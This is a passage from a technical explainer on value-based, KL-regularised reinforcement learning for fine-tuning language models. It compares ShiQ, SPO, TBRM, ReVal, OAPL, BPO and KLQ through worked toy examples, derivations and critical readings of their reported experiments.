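This example again uses the uniform reference policy and β = 1, with a reward of 1 for "ab". The reference logits are 0 everywhere except after "a", where both are 5. This offset does not change the reference policy.

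| State | Token | Reference logit | Optimal logit, first repair only | Optimal logit, ShiQ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | a | 0 | −0.073 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| prompt | b | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| after a | a | 5 | −0.693 | 5 | 0 |
| after a | b | 5 | 0.307 | 6 | 1 |
| after b | a | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| after b | b | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of optimal logits produce the optimal policy from the first section. With only the first repair, training has to lower the logits after "a" by about five, mostly to remove an offset that doesn't affect the policy, whereas ShiQ changes each logit by exactly Q.

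The detour can distort the model's probabilities even when there is no reward. If we remove the reward, keep only the first repair, and train once on "ab" with a learning rate of 0.1, averaging the squared errors over the two tokens, the errors are 5 and −5.693. The probability of opening with "a" rises from 0.5 to 0.622, and the probability of then choosing "b" falls to 0.361. ShiQ makes no change in this case.

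With the reward restored, the same ShiQ update raises the probability of opening with "a" to 0.525 and the probability of "b" to 0.550. OREO's update would do the same without the stop-gradient. A loss with the first two repairs but not the third would raise only the probability of "b", to 0.525.

Without the second repair, the multi-step loss starts with an extra error of β v_ref(s), so the offset matters less when β is small. If v_ref(s) is 20, this error is 2 at β = 0.1 and 0.02 at β = 0.001. The best β varies between tasks, so the importance of the offset probably does too.

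### Synthetic tests

Clavier and colleagues first tested ShiQ on a choice among three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. They set β to 0.5 and drew 10,000 pairs from distributions in which the worst option made up 70% or 90% of the samples. The optimal policy picks the best option about 71% of the time. ShiQ and Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) both converged to this policy, ShiQ slightly faster. CoPG squares the difference between the KL-adjusted rewards of two scored responses to the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels, as in DPO. DPO converged to a different policy because it assumes the random choices of the Bradley–Terry model, while the simulated judge always preferred the higher reward. Each episode had only one action, so the experiment did not test multi-step propagation.

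The second test used a five-by-five grid in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one version, the only reward was 7 in the far corner, and all three methods learned to reach it. In the other version, the corner was worth 3 and a square along the edge was worth 4. Only ShiQ consistently learned to collect both. It learned to reach the corner first, which left its return 4 below the best possible, and then learned to collect the other reward too.

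This result is weaker than it looks. Clavier and colleagues say that DPO and CoPG relied on trajectories with terminal rewards only. If CoPG's totals left out the reward of 4, CoPG was solving a different problem. If they included it, CoPG had almost the same optimum as ShiQ and failed for some other reason, since the timing of a reward doesn't change which trajectories are best, apart from the effect of a small discount. DPO and CoPG were also trained on good trajectories paired with random ones, while ShiQ was trained on all of them pooled together.

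### Tests on language models

For single-turn conversations, Clavier and colleagues fine-tuned Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on UltraFeedback, a set of scored responses to general instructions. Each response had one reward. On the Anthropic data, they trained for one epoch, tried four values of β from 0.001 to 1 for each method, and used a reward model to score the fine-tuned model's responses to 128 validation prompts.

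The paper plots the results as curves and gives no table of final scores. On the Anthropic data, ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards at a similar KL divergence from the reference policy, while DPO and DRO covered a narrower range of rewards. On UltraFeedback, ShiQ again matched CoPG, and DPO achieved similar rewards but moved much further from the reference policy. ShiQ's advantage over CoPG here is practical, since it doesn't need two responses to each prompt. The DRO baseline omitted the value network, so this comparison doesn't test a learned value either.

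The clearest results come from removing the repairs one at a time. On the Anthropic data, the version without the shift started with a higher validation loss and ended with lower rewards. The one-step version did not spread the reward properly across the tokens. But a version with a single squared error for the whole response did as well as full ShiQ. The reward must reach all the tokens, but a separate error at each token gives no visible benefit when each response has only one reward.

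The multi-turn test used BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns and gets a reward for each turn. ShiQ achieved higher total rewards than multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG, though all three improved on the starting model. Clavier and colleagues had only 200 conversations and kept 40 for testing. With 40 independent trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance.

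On BFCL-V3, the version without the shift again did worse. A version with one squared error per turn matched full ShiQ, and Clavier and colleagues see no reason why computing the error per token would help when rewards are given per turn. They didn't run the one-step version on this benchmark because of the cost.

### When earlier rewards help

When rewards arrived at several points, ShiQ did better than methods that use whole-response totals, both in the grid and in BFCL-V3. With one final reward per response, it only matched CoPG. This fits the idea that the position of a reward is useful information, but neither experiment isolates the effect of position. A direct test would train ShiQ twice on the same conversations, once with a reward at each turn and once with the sum of those rewards at the end.

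Giving rewards early should help by reducing noise in the credit, though it doesn't change the optimum. Suppose that opening with "a" earns 1 and the second token makes no difference. If the recorded response is "ab" and the reward comes only at the end, the second token's error starts at 1, and the first update raises the probability of "b" from 0.5 to 0.550. If the reward comes right after "a", that error is zero, and the probability of "b" rises only to 0.525. The remaining rise comes from the opening token's error, whose gradient also flows through the later log-ratios. With enough data, responses of "aa" would cancel this rise, and the values after "a" would come to include a reward placed at the end.

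Clavier and colleagues note that unpredictable replies from a user or tool bias ShiQ's squared loss too. They ran all their experiments offline and assumed a reliable reward.

### Soft Policy Optimization

ShiQ stores values in the offsets of the logits and uses a loss to make them agree with the policy. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, avoid the disagreement by defining the values through the policy. Their method, SPO, estimates V(prompt) before training and then adds up log-ratios:

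Q(sₜ,aₜ) = V̂(prompt) + β( ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₜ ),

where V̂ is the estimate. The formula assumes that only the last token earns a reward, so that the action value of a token is also the value of the next state. Since SPO uses log-probabilities instead of raw logits, offsets have no effect.

The soft Bellman equation now holds for any policy, however bad. The next token adds β log(π/π_ref) to the running sum. To compute the soft value, take the log-sum-exp of this addition under the reference policy:

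β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) · π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) = β log Σₐ π(a|s) = 0.

The soft average of the next Q-values is therefore always the current value, because probabilities sum to 1. Every TD error before the last token is zero by construction, and a loss on those tokens would have nothing to correct. Training only needs to make the final Q equal the reward, for example by minimising

L = ( V̂(prompt) + β Σₜ ρₜ − R )²,

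where R is the reward for the response. If the final Q is right for every possible response and V̂ is exact, then all the earlier values and the policy are optimal. TBRM squares a similar whole-response error, but Yuan and colleagues read the prompt's value from the logits.

In the two-token example, V(prompt) is 0.357. For "ab" under the optimal policy, the running sum goes from 0.357 to 0.620 to 1, which matches the soft values and the reward. Before training, the running sum stays at 0.357, so the error is −0.643 for "ab" and 0.357 for "aa". Unlike ShiQ, SPO can't fit "ab" by raising the prompt's value. If "ab" is the only response in the data, zero loss requires it to have a probability of 0.475, the same as under the optimal policy.

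This simplification weakens credit assignment. The same final error multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability, so the first update on "aa" lowers the probabilities of the good first token and the bad second token by the same amount. SPO defines a value at each token, but those values add no information beyond the policy and the final reward.

SPO also relies on sampling the prompt's value in advance. Cohen and colleagues give 0 for a correct program and −1 for an incorrect one. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, then

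V(prompt) = β log( p + (1 − p) exp(−1/β) ).

They estimate p from 800 responses to each problem. This takes a lot of compute, at 8 million responses for every 10,000 problems, and the estimate can still be wrong on hard problems. With their β of about 0.087, a success rate of one in a thousand gives a value of −0.60, but there is a 45% chance that none of the 800 responses succeeds, in which case the estimated value is −1.

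### Experiments on programming problems

Cohen and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems from CodeContests for 100,000 steps. One SPO run used only fresh samples, and another replaced half of them with stored correct solutions. The stored solutions came from people, the reference model, a 70B Llama model, and earlier SPO and PPO runs. The main measure was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, averaged over the CodeContests test set and another programming benchmark.

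SPO's pass@10 rose steadily throughout training, while PPO's declined somewhat. SPO with stored solutions had the highest pass@10. But on a single attempt, PPO solved 8.4% of the problems, compared with 6.3% for SPO with stored solutions and 6.0% without them. PPO had learned to write nearly the same program each time, while SPO's programs stayed more varied. Which method is better depends on whether the user can test several programs.

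SPO was also about 85% faster than PPO in elapsed time. Cohen and colleagues updated the weights on the machines that generate text every 10 batches instead of every batch, because SPO can learn from older samples. The comparison excludes the time spent estimating the prompt values, so a fair total would add the time needed to generate those 800 responses per problem.

Cohen and colleagues compared versions of the loss in shorter runs. The model learned faster with squared loss than with cross-entropy, which the long runs had used. They also tried computing an error at every token, moving the later log-ratios into the target and applying a stop-gradient to that target. With squared loss, all these errors have the same size, and the only effect is larger gradients for earlier tokens. Performance hardly changed with squared loss but became much worse with cross-entropy.

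Adding measured values improved performance significantly. Cohen and colleagues took correct solutions and searched for tokens where the chance of success changed sharply, estimating that chance from 10 completions at each point they checked. They used the estimates as targets for Q in 50,000 responses, a quarter of the training data. When they instead used the completions as ordinary training responses with only a final reward, performance was no better than the baseline. In this test, the gain therefore came from attaching the success rates to particular tokens.

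## One squared error for a whole response

SPO needs hundreds of samples per prompt to estimate the value it starts from. Yuan and colleagues' Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM) takes that value from the model's logits instead, so training needs no critic and only one response per prompt.

### How the token errors telescope

TBRM treats the logits ℓ(s,a) as Q/β + log π_ref, the convention of ShiQ's first repair. With v(s) again for the log-sum-exp of the logits, the soft Bellman equation fails at one token by

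ℓ(s,a) − r(s,a)/β − log π_ref(a|s) − v(s').

Since ℓ(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s), this is the same as

v(s) − v(s') + log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) − r(s,a)/β.

Adding up these errors over a response y with total reward R cancels every v after the prompt s₁, as in path consistency learning. TBRM squares what remains:

L_TBRM = ( v(s₁) + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − R/β )².

If this error is zero for every possible response, then π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R/β − v(s₁)). Because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, v(s₁) must equal V(prompt)/β, so π is the optimal policy. One equation per response is therefore enough to determine the policy at every token.

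TBRM squares the sum of the token errors in a response, which determines the level of the logits only at the prompt. Squaring each token's error separately would determine it in every state. TBRM therefore uses the logits as Q-values only for the first token. After training, the log-ratios within a response approximate soft advantages, but v(s) halfway through the response could be any number.

Gradients have to flow through v(s₁) as well as through the log-probabilities. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions that earn 1 and 0, with β = 0.1 and a model that can only represent the logits (0, 0) or (10, 0). If training starts at (0, 0) and holds v(s₁) at its previous value during each round, the total squared error is 87 at (0, 0) and 148 at (10, 0), so the model never moves to the better logits. If v(s₁) changes with the policy, the error at (10, 0) is about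 1. A model with only two settings is artificial, but the example shows that a frozen value can block a change in policy.

### The convergence theorem

Yuan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained policy π̂ falls short of the optimal KL-penalised return by at most

Õ( √( H · C · ( β²ε + H²d/N ) ) ),

where H is the maximum response length, N the number of responses, d the number of parameters and ε the gap between the final training loss and its minimum. Õ hides constants and logarithms. C measures coverage. It is 1 plus the largest χ² divergence, at any position, between the state-token pairs of the behaviour policy and those of any policy the model can represent.

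The theorem assumes that some parameter setting gives exactly the optimal Q-values, that the logits, their gradients and log π_ref are bounded, and that the parameters lie in a bounded region. It also assumes that the responses are independent draws from one fixed behaviour policy and that the next state is predictable.

The bound is far too loose to be informative at the scale of the experiments. With 1.5 billion parameters, a limit of 2,048 tokens and the roughly 97,000 responses in a single-response run, it is about 11 million even with perfect coverage and perfect optimisation, while the reward for a correct answer is 1.

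To handle long responses, the proof uses a lemma from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, three of the researchers behind TBRM. The lemma bounds the average whole-response error under a new policy using only the mismatch in single states and actions. Without it, a squared error over a whole response would seem to require data that cover whole responses, and the ratio between two policies' probabilities for a response can grow exponentially with length. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie used the lemma to prove that learning from final outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the length, under standard assumptions about coverage. Yuan and colleagues simplify the lemma's proof and tighten the bound by a factor of H².

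For text, most of this gain disappears. The lemma helps in a maze, where many paths lead to the same square and the mismatch at that square can stay small. A text state contains every earlier token, so the probability of reaching it is the probability of writing that whole prefix. At the last token, the "single-state" mismatch is therefore the mismatch between whole responses. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses evenly between two tokens at each position and the trained policy picks one of them 90% of the time. Then 1 + χ² grows by a factor of 1.64 per token and reaches about 3 × 10²¹ after 100 tokens.

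C can be infinite, although Yuan and colleagues describe TBRM as converging from arbitrary off-policy data. If "ab" is the only recorded response in the two-token example, TBRM reaches zero loss by setting v(s₁) to 1/β and leaving the reference policy unchanged. OREO and ShiQ have the same coverage problem.

### TBRM against PPO and GRPO

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems, using 760 batches of 128 prompts and β = 0.002. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

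| Method | Responses per prompt | AIME24, 1.5B | Average, 1.5B | AIME24, 7B | Average, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 5.0 | 23.8 | 10.6 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 11.4 | 32.9 | 25.4 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 13.2 | 33.8 | 24.1 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 13.0 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 14.3 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 45.4 |

TBRM's average score was about a point higher in each like-for-like comparison. Its best AIME24 score, 30.5%, is 1.6 points above GRPO's, a difference of about half a problem. The experiments kept PPO and GRPO close to recommended settings but used two different learning rates for TBRM, both higher than PPO's, so some of the lead could come from tuning.

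TBRM's savings in time and memory are clearer. With one response per prompt on the 7-billion-parameter model, TBRM took 22.5% less time per step than PPO and used 33% less GPU memory, because it has no critic. It also ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses, but its average accuracy was 1.3 points lower. When both used four responses, TBRM and GRPO needed about the same computing resources.

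All of this training used fresh samples from the current model. The experiments therefore don't test learning from text that another policy produced, which is the property the theorem is about.

### Training with no reward

ReVal, the successor to TBRM, comes from a different group, Wang and colleagues (not the group behind OREO), whose paper appeared in March 2026. They object that TBRM moves the model even when all rewards are zero, so it fails the test of calibrated initialisation that ShiQ passes. With zero rewards, TBRM's error at the start of training is v(s₁), which depends on the arbitrary level of the pretrained logits.

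The two-token example shows how this can go wrong. Both logits at the prompt start at 3 and all others at 0, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1. Then v(s₁) = log(2e³) = 3.69. For the correct response "ab", TBRM's error is 3.69 + 0 − 1 = +2.69. A positive error means the response looks too likely, so a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 lowers the probabilities of opening with "a" and of then choosing "b" from 0.5 to 0.37 each. The probability of the correct response falls from 25% to 14%.

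ReVal subtracts the starting level:

L_ReVal = ( v(s₁) − v_ref(s₁) + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − R/β )².

Its error for "ab" is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The same step raises both probabilities to 0.55, so the probability of the response rises from 25% to 30%.

The example exaggerates the problem because β = 1 makes the reward small compared with the logits. TBRM uses β = 0.002, so a correct answer contributes R/β = 500, and v(s₁) would have to exceed 500 to reverse the update. At β = 0.02, the reward term is only 50, and an offset of 20 would cancel 40% of it.

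Fresh samples also weaken the effect. Averaged over the model's own responses, the gradient of log π(y) is zero, so adding the same number to every error mostly adds noise. The remaining gradient, through v(s₁), lowers each first-token logit in proportion to the token's probability, which temporarily flattens the distribution over first tokens. This drift also occurs in a real network. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues with all rewards fixed at zero, the KL divergence between TBRM's policy and the reference policy had not returned to zero after about 600 steps.

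### Is TBRM's optimum wrong?

Wang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that with zero reward, the reference policy isn't the optimum of TBRM's loss. They argue that the log-ratio has to cancel v(s₁), which pulls the policy away from the reference, but v(s₁) can change too. Subtracting 3.69 from both logits at the prompt gives (−0.69, −0.69). This leaves the policy unchanged and makes v(s₁) zero, so the error is zero on all four responses.

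No other policy has zero error on every response when R = 0. Zero error means π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(−v(s₁)) for every response y, and since both sets of probabilities sum to 1, v(s₁) must be zero and π must equal π_ref. The claim is therefore false for any model that can shift its first-token logits freely. The zero-reward experiment doesn't show otherwise, since a run that hasn't returned to the reference policy after 600 steps may just be converging slowly.

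With rewards, too, both losses have the same optimal policy. In the example with starting logits of 3, v(s₁) is 0.36 at TBRM's optimum and 4.05 at ReVal's, but both policies produce "ab" 47.5% of the time. ReVal's correction improves the start of training and the path from there, which still helps a model that never gets close to the optimum. At β = 0.002, if the reference policy solves a problem half the time, v(s₁) would have to reach about 499, which is unlikely in short fine-tuning runs with small learning rates.

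ReVal's loss is ShiQ's error at the prompt, apart from a factor of −β. Clavier and colleagues had already found, in offline tests, that a version of ShiQ with one squared error per response did as well as the full method. The step-by-step terms in ReVal's loss cancel in the sum, although Wang and colleagues describe the loss as combining step-by-step signals with the final outcome. ReVal's main addition is online training with stored responses.

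### Replaying old responses

Policy-gradient training normally discards each batch after use. Language models are almost never trained off-policy, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to the instability that importance weights often cause. The squared error, like path consistency learning, doesn't need these weights.

ReVal keeps the 5,120 most recent responses. Each round adds 1,024 new ones, eight for each of 128 prompts, and replaces the oldest. The model then takes one gradient step on the new batch and one on a random batch of the stored responses. A response stays for only five rounds, so it contributes to two updates on average instead of one.

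When Wang and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, more reuse greatly reduced the amount of generation needed. On a problem that the starting model solved 10% of the time, ReVal with eight updates per round reached a score of 95 after 9 rounds, while GRPO took 33 rounds. On two easier problems, ReVal was 4.1 and 5.2 times as fast. These comparisons count only rounds of generation, and ReVal's 9 rounds still took 72 gradient steps.

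The main experiments used 650 rounds on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. The smaller model is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the larger is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a test of science questions.

| Model | Start | GRPO | TBRM | ReVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 34.7 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 45.6 |
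| 7B | 25.7 | 38.4 | 36.9 | 39.6 |

ReVal came first on both models, but half of its 1.2-point lead over GRPO on the larger model comes from GPQA. On AIME24, GRPO did slightly better on that model, with 34.8% against 34.0%. These runs also don't separate the effect of the new loss from that of the extra training. ReVal took two gradient steps per round, and on the 7-billion-parameter model it also had centred rewards and reference resets. Running TBRM with the same store and number of updates would show how much the correction at the prompt contributes.

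TBRM beats GRPO by 1.1 points in its own paper but loses to it by 1.5 points in ReVal's. Both papers train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and use largely the same mathematics benchmarks. On AIME24, for example, TBRM scored 30.5% in its own paper and 30.8% in ReVal's, while GRPO scored 28.9% and 34.8%. GRPO seems to have been a stronger baseline in ReVal's paper, which used eight responses per prompt instead of four, a more permissive upper clipping limit and no KL penalty. The comparison is rough, though, because the untrained model's score also differs, at 10.6% and 19.0%. Such differences in setup have a larger effect than the margin by which each paper's own method wins.

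Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model with a single response per prompt. ReVal scored higher than GRPO on average, with leads of 4.8 points on AIME and 4.6 on GPQA. GRPO is a weak baseline in this setting because it has no other response to compare with, so its usual formula gives no useful advantage. Wang and colleagues don't explain what they used instead.

In the same setting, ReVal with eight updates per round took an average of 470 rounds and about 6.2 hours to reach its best scores, while GRPO took 580 rounds and about 7.5 hours. Generation took 36.8 seconds per round and each update took 2.8 seconds, so extra updates add comparatively little time. However, these figures don't quite agree, because both methods averaged about 47 seconds per round, although seven extra updates should have added about 20 seconds to each of ReVal's rounds.

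### Resetting the reference policy

Without further changes, ReVal stopped improving on the 7-billion-parameter model after about 200 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the log-ratio, which grows for rewarded responses until it offsets the reward and leaves little error to learn from. They therefore replace the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. They tried intervals of 50, 200 and 400 steps, and 200 worked best. With an interval of 400, accuracy rose sharply at about step 400, which supports their explanation.

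A reset also changes the optimal policy. If each stage reached its optimum, the policy after k stages would be proportional to π_ref exp(kR/β), the optimum for a KL weight of β/k. In the two-token example with β = 1, "ab" has a probability of 47.5% after one stage, 71% after two and 87% after three. With enough resets, the penalty still slows the model's movement away from its starting policy but no longer limits the total distance.

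*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by removing the KL penalty from training with stored responses, and reports better results in every environment after doing so. Old responses already diverge greatly from the reference policy, and penalising that divergence suppressed useful updates. ReVal can't set β to zero because its loss divides by β, so it has to loosen the penalty through resets instead.

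The best β depends on response length, since the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Wang and colleagues used 0.002 for the smaller model, whose responses were about 5,000 tokens long, and 0.02 for the larger one, whose responses were about 600. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token, the penalty term β log(π/π_ref) is 0.10 for the long responses and 0.12 for the short ones. On the larger model, β = 0.2 kept the policy too close to the reference, and β = 0.002 eventually caused training to collapse.

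### What wrong answers teach

When correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, a wrong answer has no reward term. Its error is v(s₁) − v_ref(s₁) plus its log-ratio, which is zero at the start of training. Wang and colleagues conclude that training only pulls a wrong answer's probability back towards its probability under the reference policy, never below it.

This is accurate for the first updates, but their gradient formula leaves out the term through v(s₁). Training on a correct answer raises v(s₁), after which a wrong answer to the same prompt has a positive error. In the two-token example, one ReVal step on "ab" gives "aa" an error of 0.095, so the next step on "aa" makes it less likely. At the optimum, each wrong response has a probability of 17.5%, down from 25%. With real models, v(s₁) rises too slowly. At β = 0.02, it would have to rise by about 49 to balance a problem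 that the reference policy solves half the time, and until then wrong answers have too little effect on the updates.

Centring the rewards lowers the probability of wrong answers from the first step. If half the responses to a prompt are correct, subtracting the group's mean reward gives them +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Subtracting the same constant from all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Centred rewards worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model. Rewards of +1 and −1 did worse and could even lower accuracy, perhaps partly because doubling the gap between right and wrong has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Centring needs several responses per prompt, however, so ReVal's results on the larger model don't show that one response is enough.

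Another option is to centre the errors themselves, by subtracting from each response's error the average error of the other responses to the same prompt. This cancels v(s₁) and any offset in the logits. With starting logits of 3 and one copy of each two-token response, TBRM's errors are 2.69 for "ab" and 3.69 for the others. After centring they are −1 and +0.33, so the correct response gains probability and the wrong ones lose it. With two responses per prompt, the centred loss becomes CoPG's pairwise loss. It no longer trains v(s₁), but adding a small multiple of the original squared error would restore that.

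In some tasks, changing the prompt can also turn a failed response into a success. If the prompt asks for a calculation that gives 24 and the model's calculation gives 17, the response is a correct answer to a prompt asking for 17. The loss can be computed on such data because it doesn't depend on who wrote the response or why. But if a relabelled prompt appears only with successes, the model can fit them all by raising v(s₁) without improving the policy.

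### Estimating the prompt's value from a group

If v(s₁) is slow to reach the right level, one might drop it. Wang and colleagues tried this with centred rewards, and training was stable only at β = 0.2. At 0.02, where ReVal was stable under the same conditions, gradients grew to about 10,000. Removing the value also changes the optimum, although they say it doesn't. The value makes the probabilities sum to 1. Without it, zero error in the two-token example with uncentred rewards would require a probability of 0.68 for "ab" and 0.25 for each of the other three responses, which add up to 1.43.

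One can estimate it from samples instead. A*-PO, the method of *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), does so before training, as SPO does, and then needs one fresh response per prompt. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, use the current group of responses. Their method, OAPL, minimises

( β log( π(y) / π_gen(y) ) − R + V̂ )², with V̂ = β log( average of exp(R/β) over the group ),

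where π_gen is the copy of the model that generated the responses. It serves as behaviour policy and reference policy at once. At intervals, OAPL copies the trained weights into π_gen and discards all stored responses, so each estimate of V̂ uses samples from one policy only. Every such copy is also a reference reset.

OAPL works with much older data than ReVal's store contains. In the programming experiments, the copy of the model that generated responses lagged behind the copy being trained by up to 400 gradient steps. The trained model matched DeepCoder, a public model trained by GRPO, using about a third as many generated responses. OAPL also beat a version of GRPO that uses importance weights on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

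It treats wrong answers in the opposite way to ReVal at the start of training. With β = 0.02 and half the group correct, V̂ is 0.986, so a correct response has an advantage of 0.014 and a wrong one −0.986. Nearly all the learning would come from making wrong answers less likely. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) points out that the implementations of A*-PO and OAPL depart from the theory by using a larger β for the advantages than for the penalty. With β = 1 in V̂, the advantages would be 0.38 and −0.62. The paper also finds that the policy these losses aim for is sensitive to this normalisation.

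Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, avoid the soft value altogether. Their method, BPO, aims for a single improvement step from the behaviour policy μ, with π⁺ proportional to μ exp(ηA), where A is the ordinary advantage under μ and η a step size. Taking logarithms leaves an unknown normalising constant at each token. Since advantages average to zero under μ, that constant must equal the KL divergence of μ from π⁺. The advantages themselves telescope to R minus the prompt's average reward, so the whole response has the error

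η( R − V_μ(prompt) ) − Σₜ [ log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ) ) + KLₜ( μ ‖ π ) ].

A group's mean reward is an unbiased estimate of V_μ(prompt), whereas V̂ in OAPL is biased for small groups. Song and colleagues prove that π⁺ is the only policy with zero squared error on the responses that μ can generate. Each token's part of the error averages to zero under μ, whatever tokens came before it, so if the total error is zero for every response, the running sum must be zero at every token.

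In the two-token example with a uniform μ and η = 1, π⁺ chooses "a" as the first token with probability 0.622 and then "b" with probability 0.731. Under the optimal policy for β = 1, these probabilities are 0.650 and 0.731. The probability of "a" is lower under π⁺ because A is computed as if the second token will be sampled from μ rather than from an improved policy.

Song and colleagues train with a modified GRPO loss instead of the squared error. To derive it, they fix the error at its value at the start of the update, which turns it into GRPO's advantage, and approximate the KL term using only the sampled token's probability. The resulting loss replaces GRPO's ratio π/μ with the weight (1.1 − μ)/(1.1 − π), capped at 3. If a rare token's probability rises from 1% to 2%, GRPO's ratio doubles and clipping stops a further increase, while BPO's weight rises only to about 1.01.

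BPO was tested by training a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token, on mathematics problems. Averaged over three years of AIME, BPO scored 50.5%, compared with 39.5% for a version of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit and 47.4% for CISPO, the best of the four baselines. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored highest on the test itself. At the end of training, BPO scored 49.4% and the best baseline 45.5%. These gains support the new weight on each token, but they don't test the squared whole-response error, which the approximations removed.

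## Value losses in online training

KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ) keeps PPO's training routine but replaces the separate losses for policy and critic with a single regression. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write the action value the way DQO does:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

Here V(s) comes from a value head on the language model instead of a separate network. Only this head starts from random weights, since the policy starts as the reference policy.

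### KLQ's regression target

After sampling a batch, KLQ computes a TD error for each token,

δₜ = r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ,aₜ),

and from these errors a target,

Gₜ = Q(sₜ,aₜ) + δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …,

with λ as in PPO's advantages. It then holds the targets fixed and makes four passes over the batch, minimising (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − Gₜ)². No loss trains the policy directly. Fitting Q changes the log-ratios, and the log-ratios are the policy.

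The next-state term in δ is the average of Q over the next token, minus the KL penalty in that state. With this form of Q, the average equals V(s') plus the same penalty, so the term reduces to V(s').

At λ = 1, the target is the remaining reward minus β times the sum of the log-ratios of all later tokens. In the two-token example, suppose that β = 1 and each round fits Q exactly. In the first round, the uniform reference policy finishes the responses, so opening with "a" has a value of 0.5. The probability of opening with "a" rises to 0.622, and the probability of "b" after "a" rises to 0.731. In the second round, the expected reward after "a" is 0.731, but the second token now has a KL penalty of 0.111. The value of opening with "a" is therefore 0.620, and its probability becomes 0.650, the KL-penalised optimum.

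### KLQ's relation to PPO

KLQ minimizes a squared error. As with OREO, this error initially equals PPO's advantage estimate with the KL penalty included in the reward, and for KLQ this holds for any λ. Because KLQ uses fresh samples, its first gradient step on a batch combines an ordinary policy-gradient step with a critic update.

KLQ and PPO differ in the later gradient steps on the same batch. PPO clips the change in a token's probability, whereas KLQ keeps updating until Q reaches its target, which can require a much larger change. With β = 0.05, the weight used in the experiments, an advantage of 0.5 would require a token's log-probability to rise by 10 if V(s) stayed the same. In practice, changes in V(s) correct much of the error, because the gradient with respect to V(s) is 20 times the gradient with respect to log π.

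Brown and colleagues also prove a more general equivalence. If each round moves Q only a fraction α of the way to its usual target, the exact solution is the policy that maximises the expected advantage minus two penalties, one for departing from the reference policy and one for departing from the previous round's policy. The second penalty has weight β(1 − α)/α and serves the same purpose as PPO's clipping. But all the experiments use α = 1, which makes this weight zero. In the setting they tested, KLQ is therefore equivalent to a version of PPO with neither clipping nor a penalty for departing from the previous round's policy, and only the limited number of gradient steps keeps the policy close to the previous one. The proof also assumes an exact fit at every state and token.

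### KLQ against PPO

Brown and colleagues used KLQ and PPO to train 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The two methods ended with similar rewards, though KLQ sometimes lagged on the dialogues. When they varied β, neither method clearly earned more reward than the other for a given KL divergence. Each run took about five hours on four GPUs, and training times were almost identical (5 hours 16 minutes for both on summarisation), as expected, since both methods train a value head. The comparison somewhat favours PPO, because both methods used a software library's default settings for PPO.

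GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, preferred KLQ's responses to PPO's at every value of β on both tasks. This evidence is limited because the comparison used only 32 prompts per task, with each pair of responses judged in both orders. It also used the same prompts at each β, so the wins aren't independent. With 32 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine points. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ's more principled handling of the KL penalty might explain the preference, but PPO with the penalty in its reward optimises the same objective, so any advantage would have to come from the path training takes.

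In summarization, the best λ was about 0.95, although larger values sometimes led to faster learning at first. In mathematics, DQO lost accuracy when λ fell from 1 to 0.95. This difference may arise because summaries are much shorter than mathematical solutions, so a final reward loses less weight before it reaches the first tokens.

### VIMPO's implied values

*VIMPO* (Value-Implicit Policy Optimization; Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removes the value head as well. It computes values from the policy's log-ratios and uses sampled rewards to correct them.

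Their V(s) is the ordinary expected reward, with no KL penalties counted in it. Write ρₜ for the log-ratio of token t, as before, and K(s) for the KL divergence of π from π_ref in state s. The derivation assumes that in each state the policy maximises the average of Q minus βK(s). The solution has the familiar form π = π_ref exp(Q/β)/Z, so

βρₜ = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − β log Z(sₜ).

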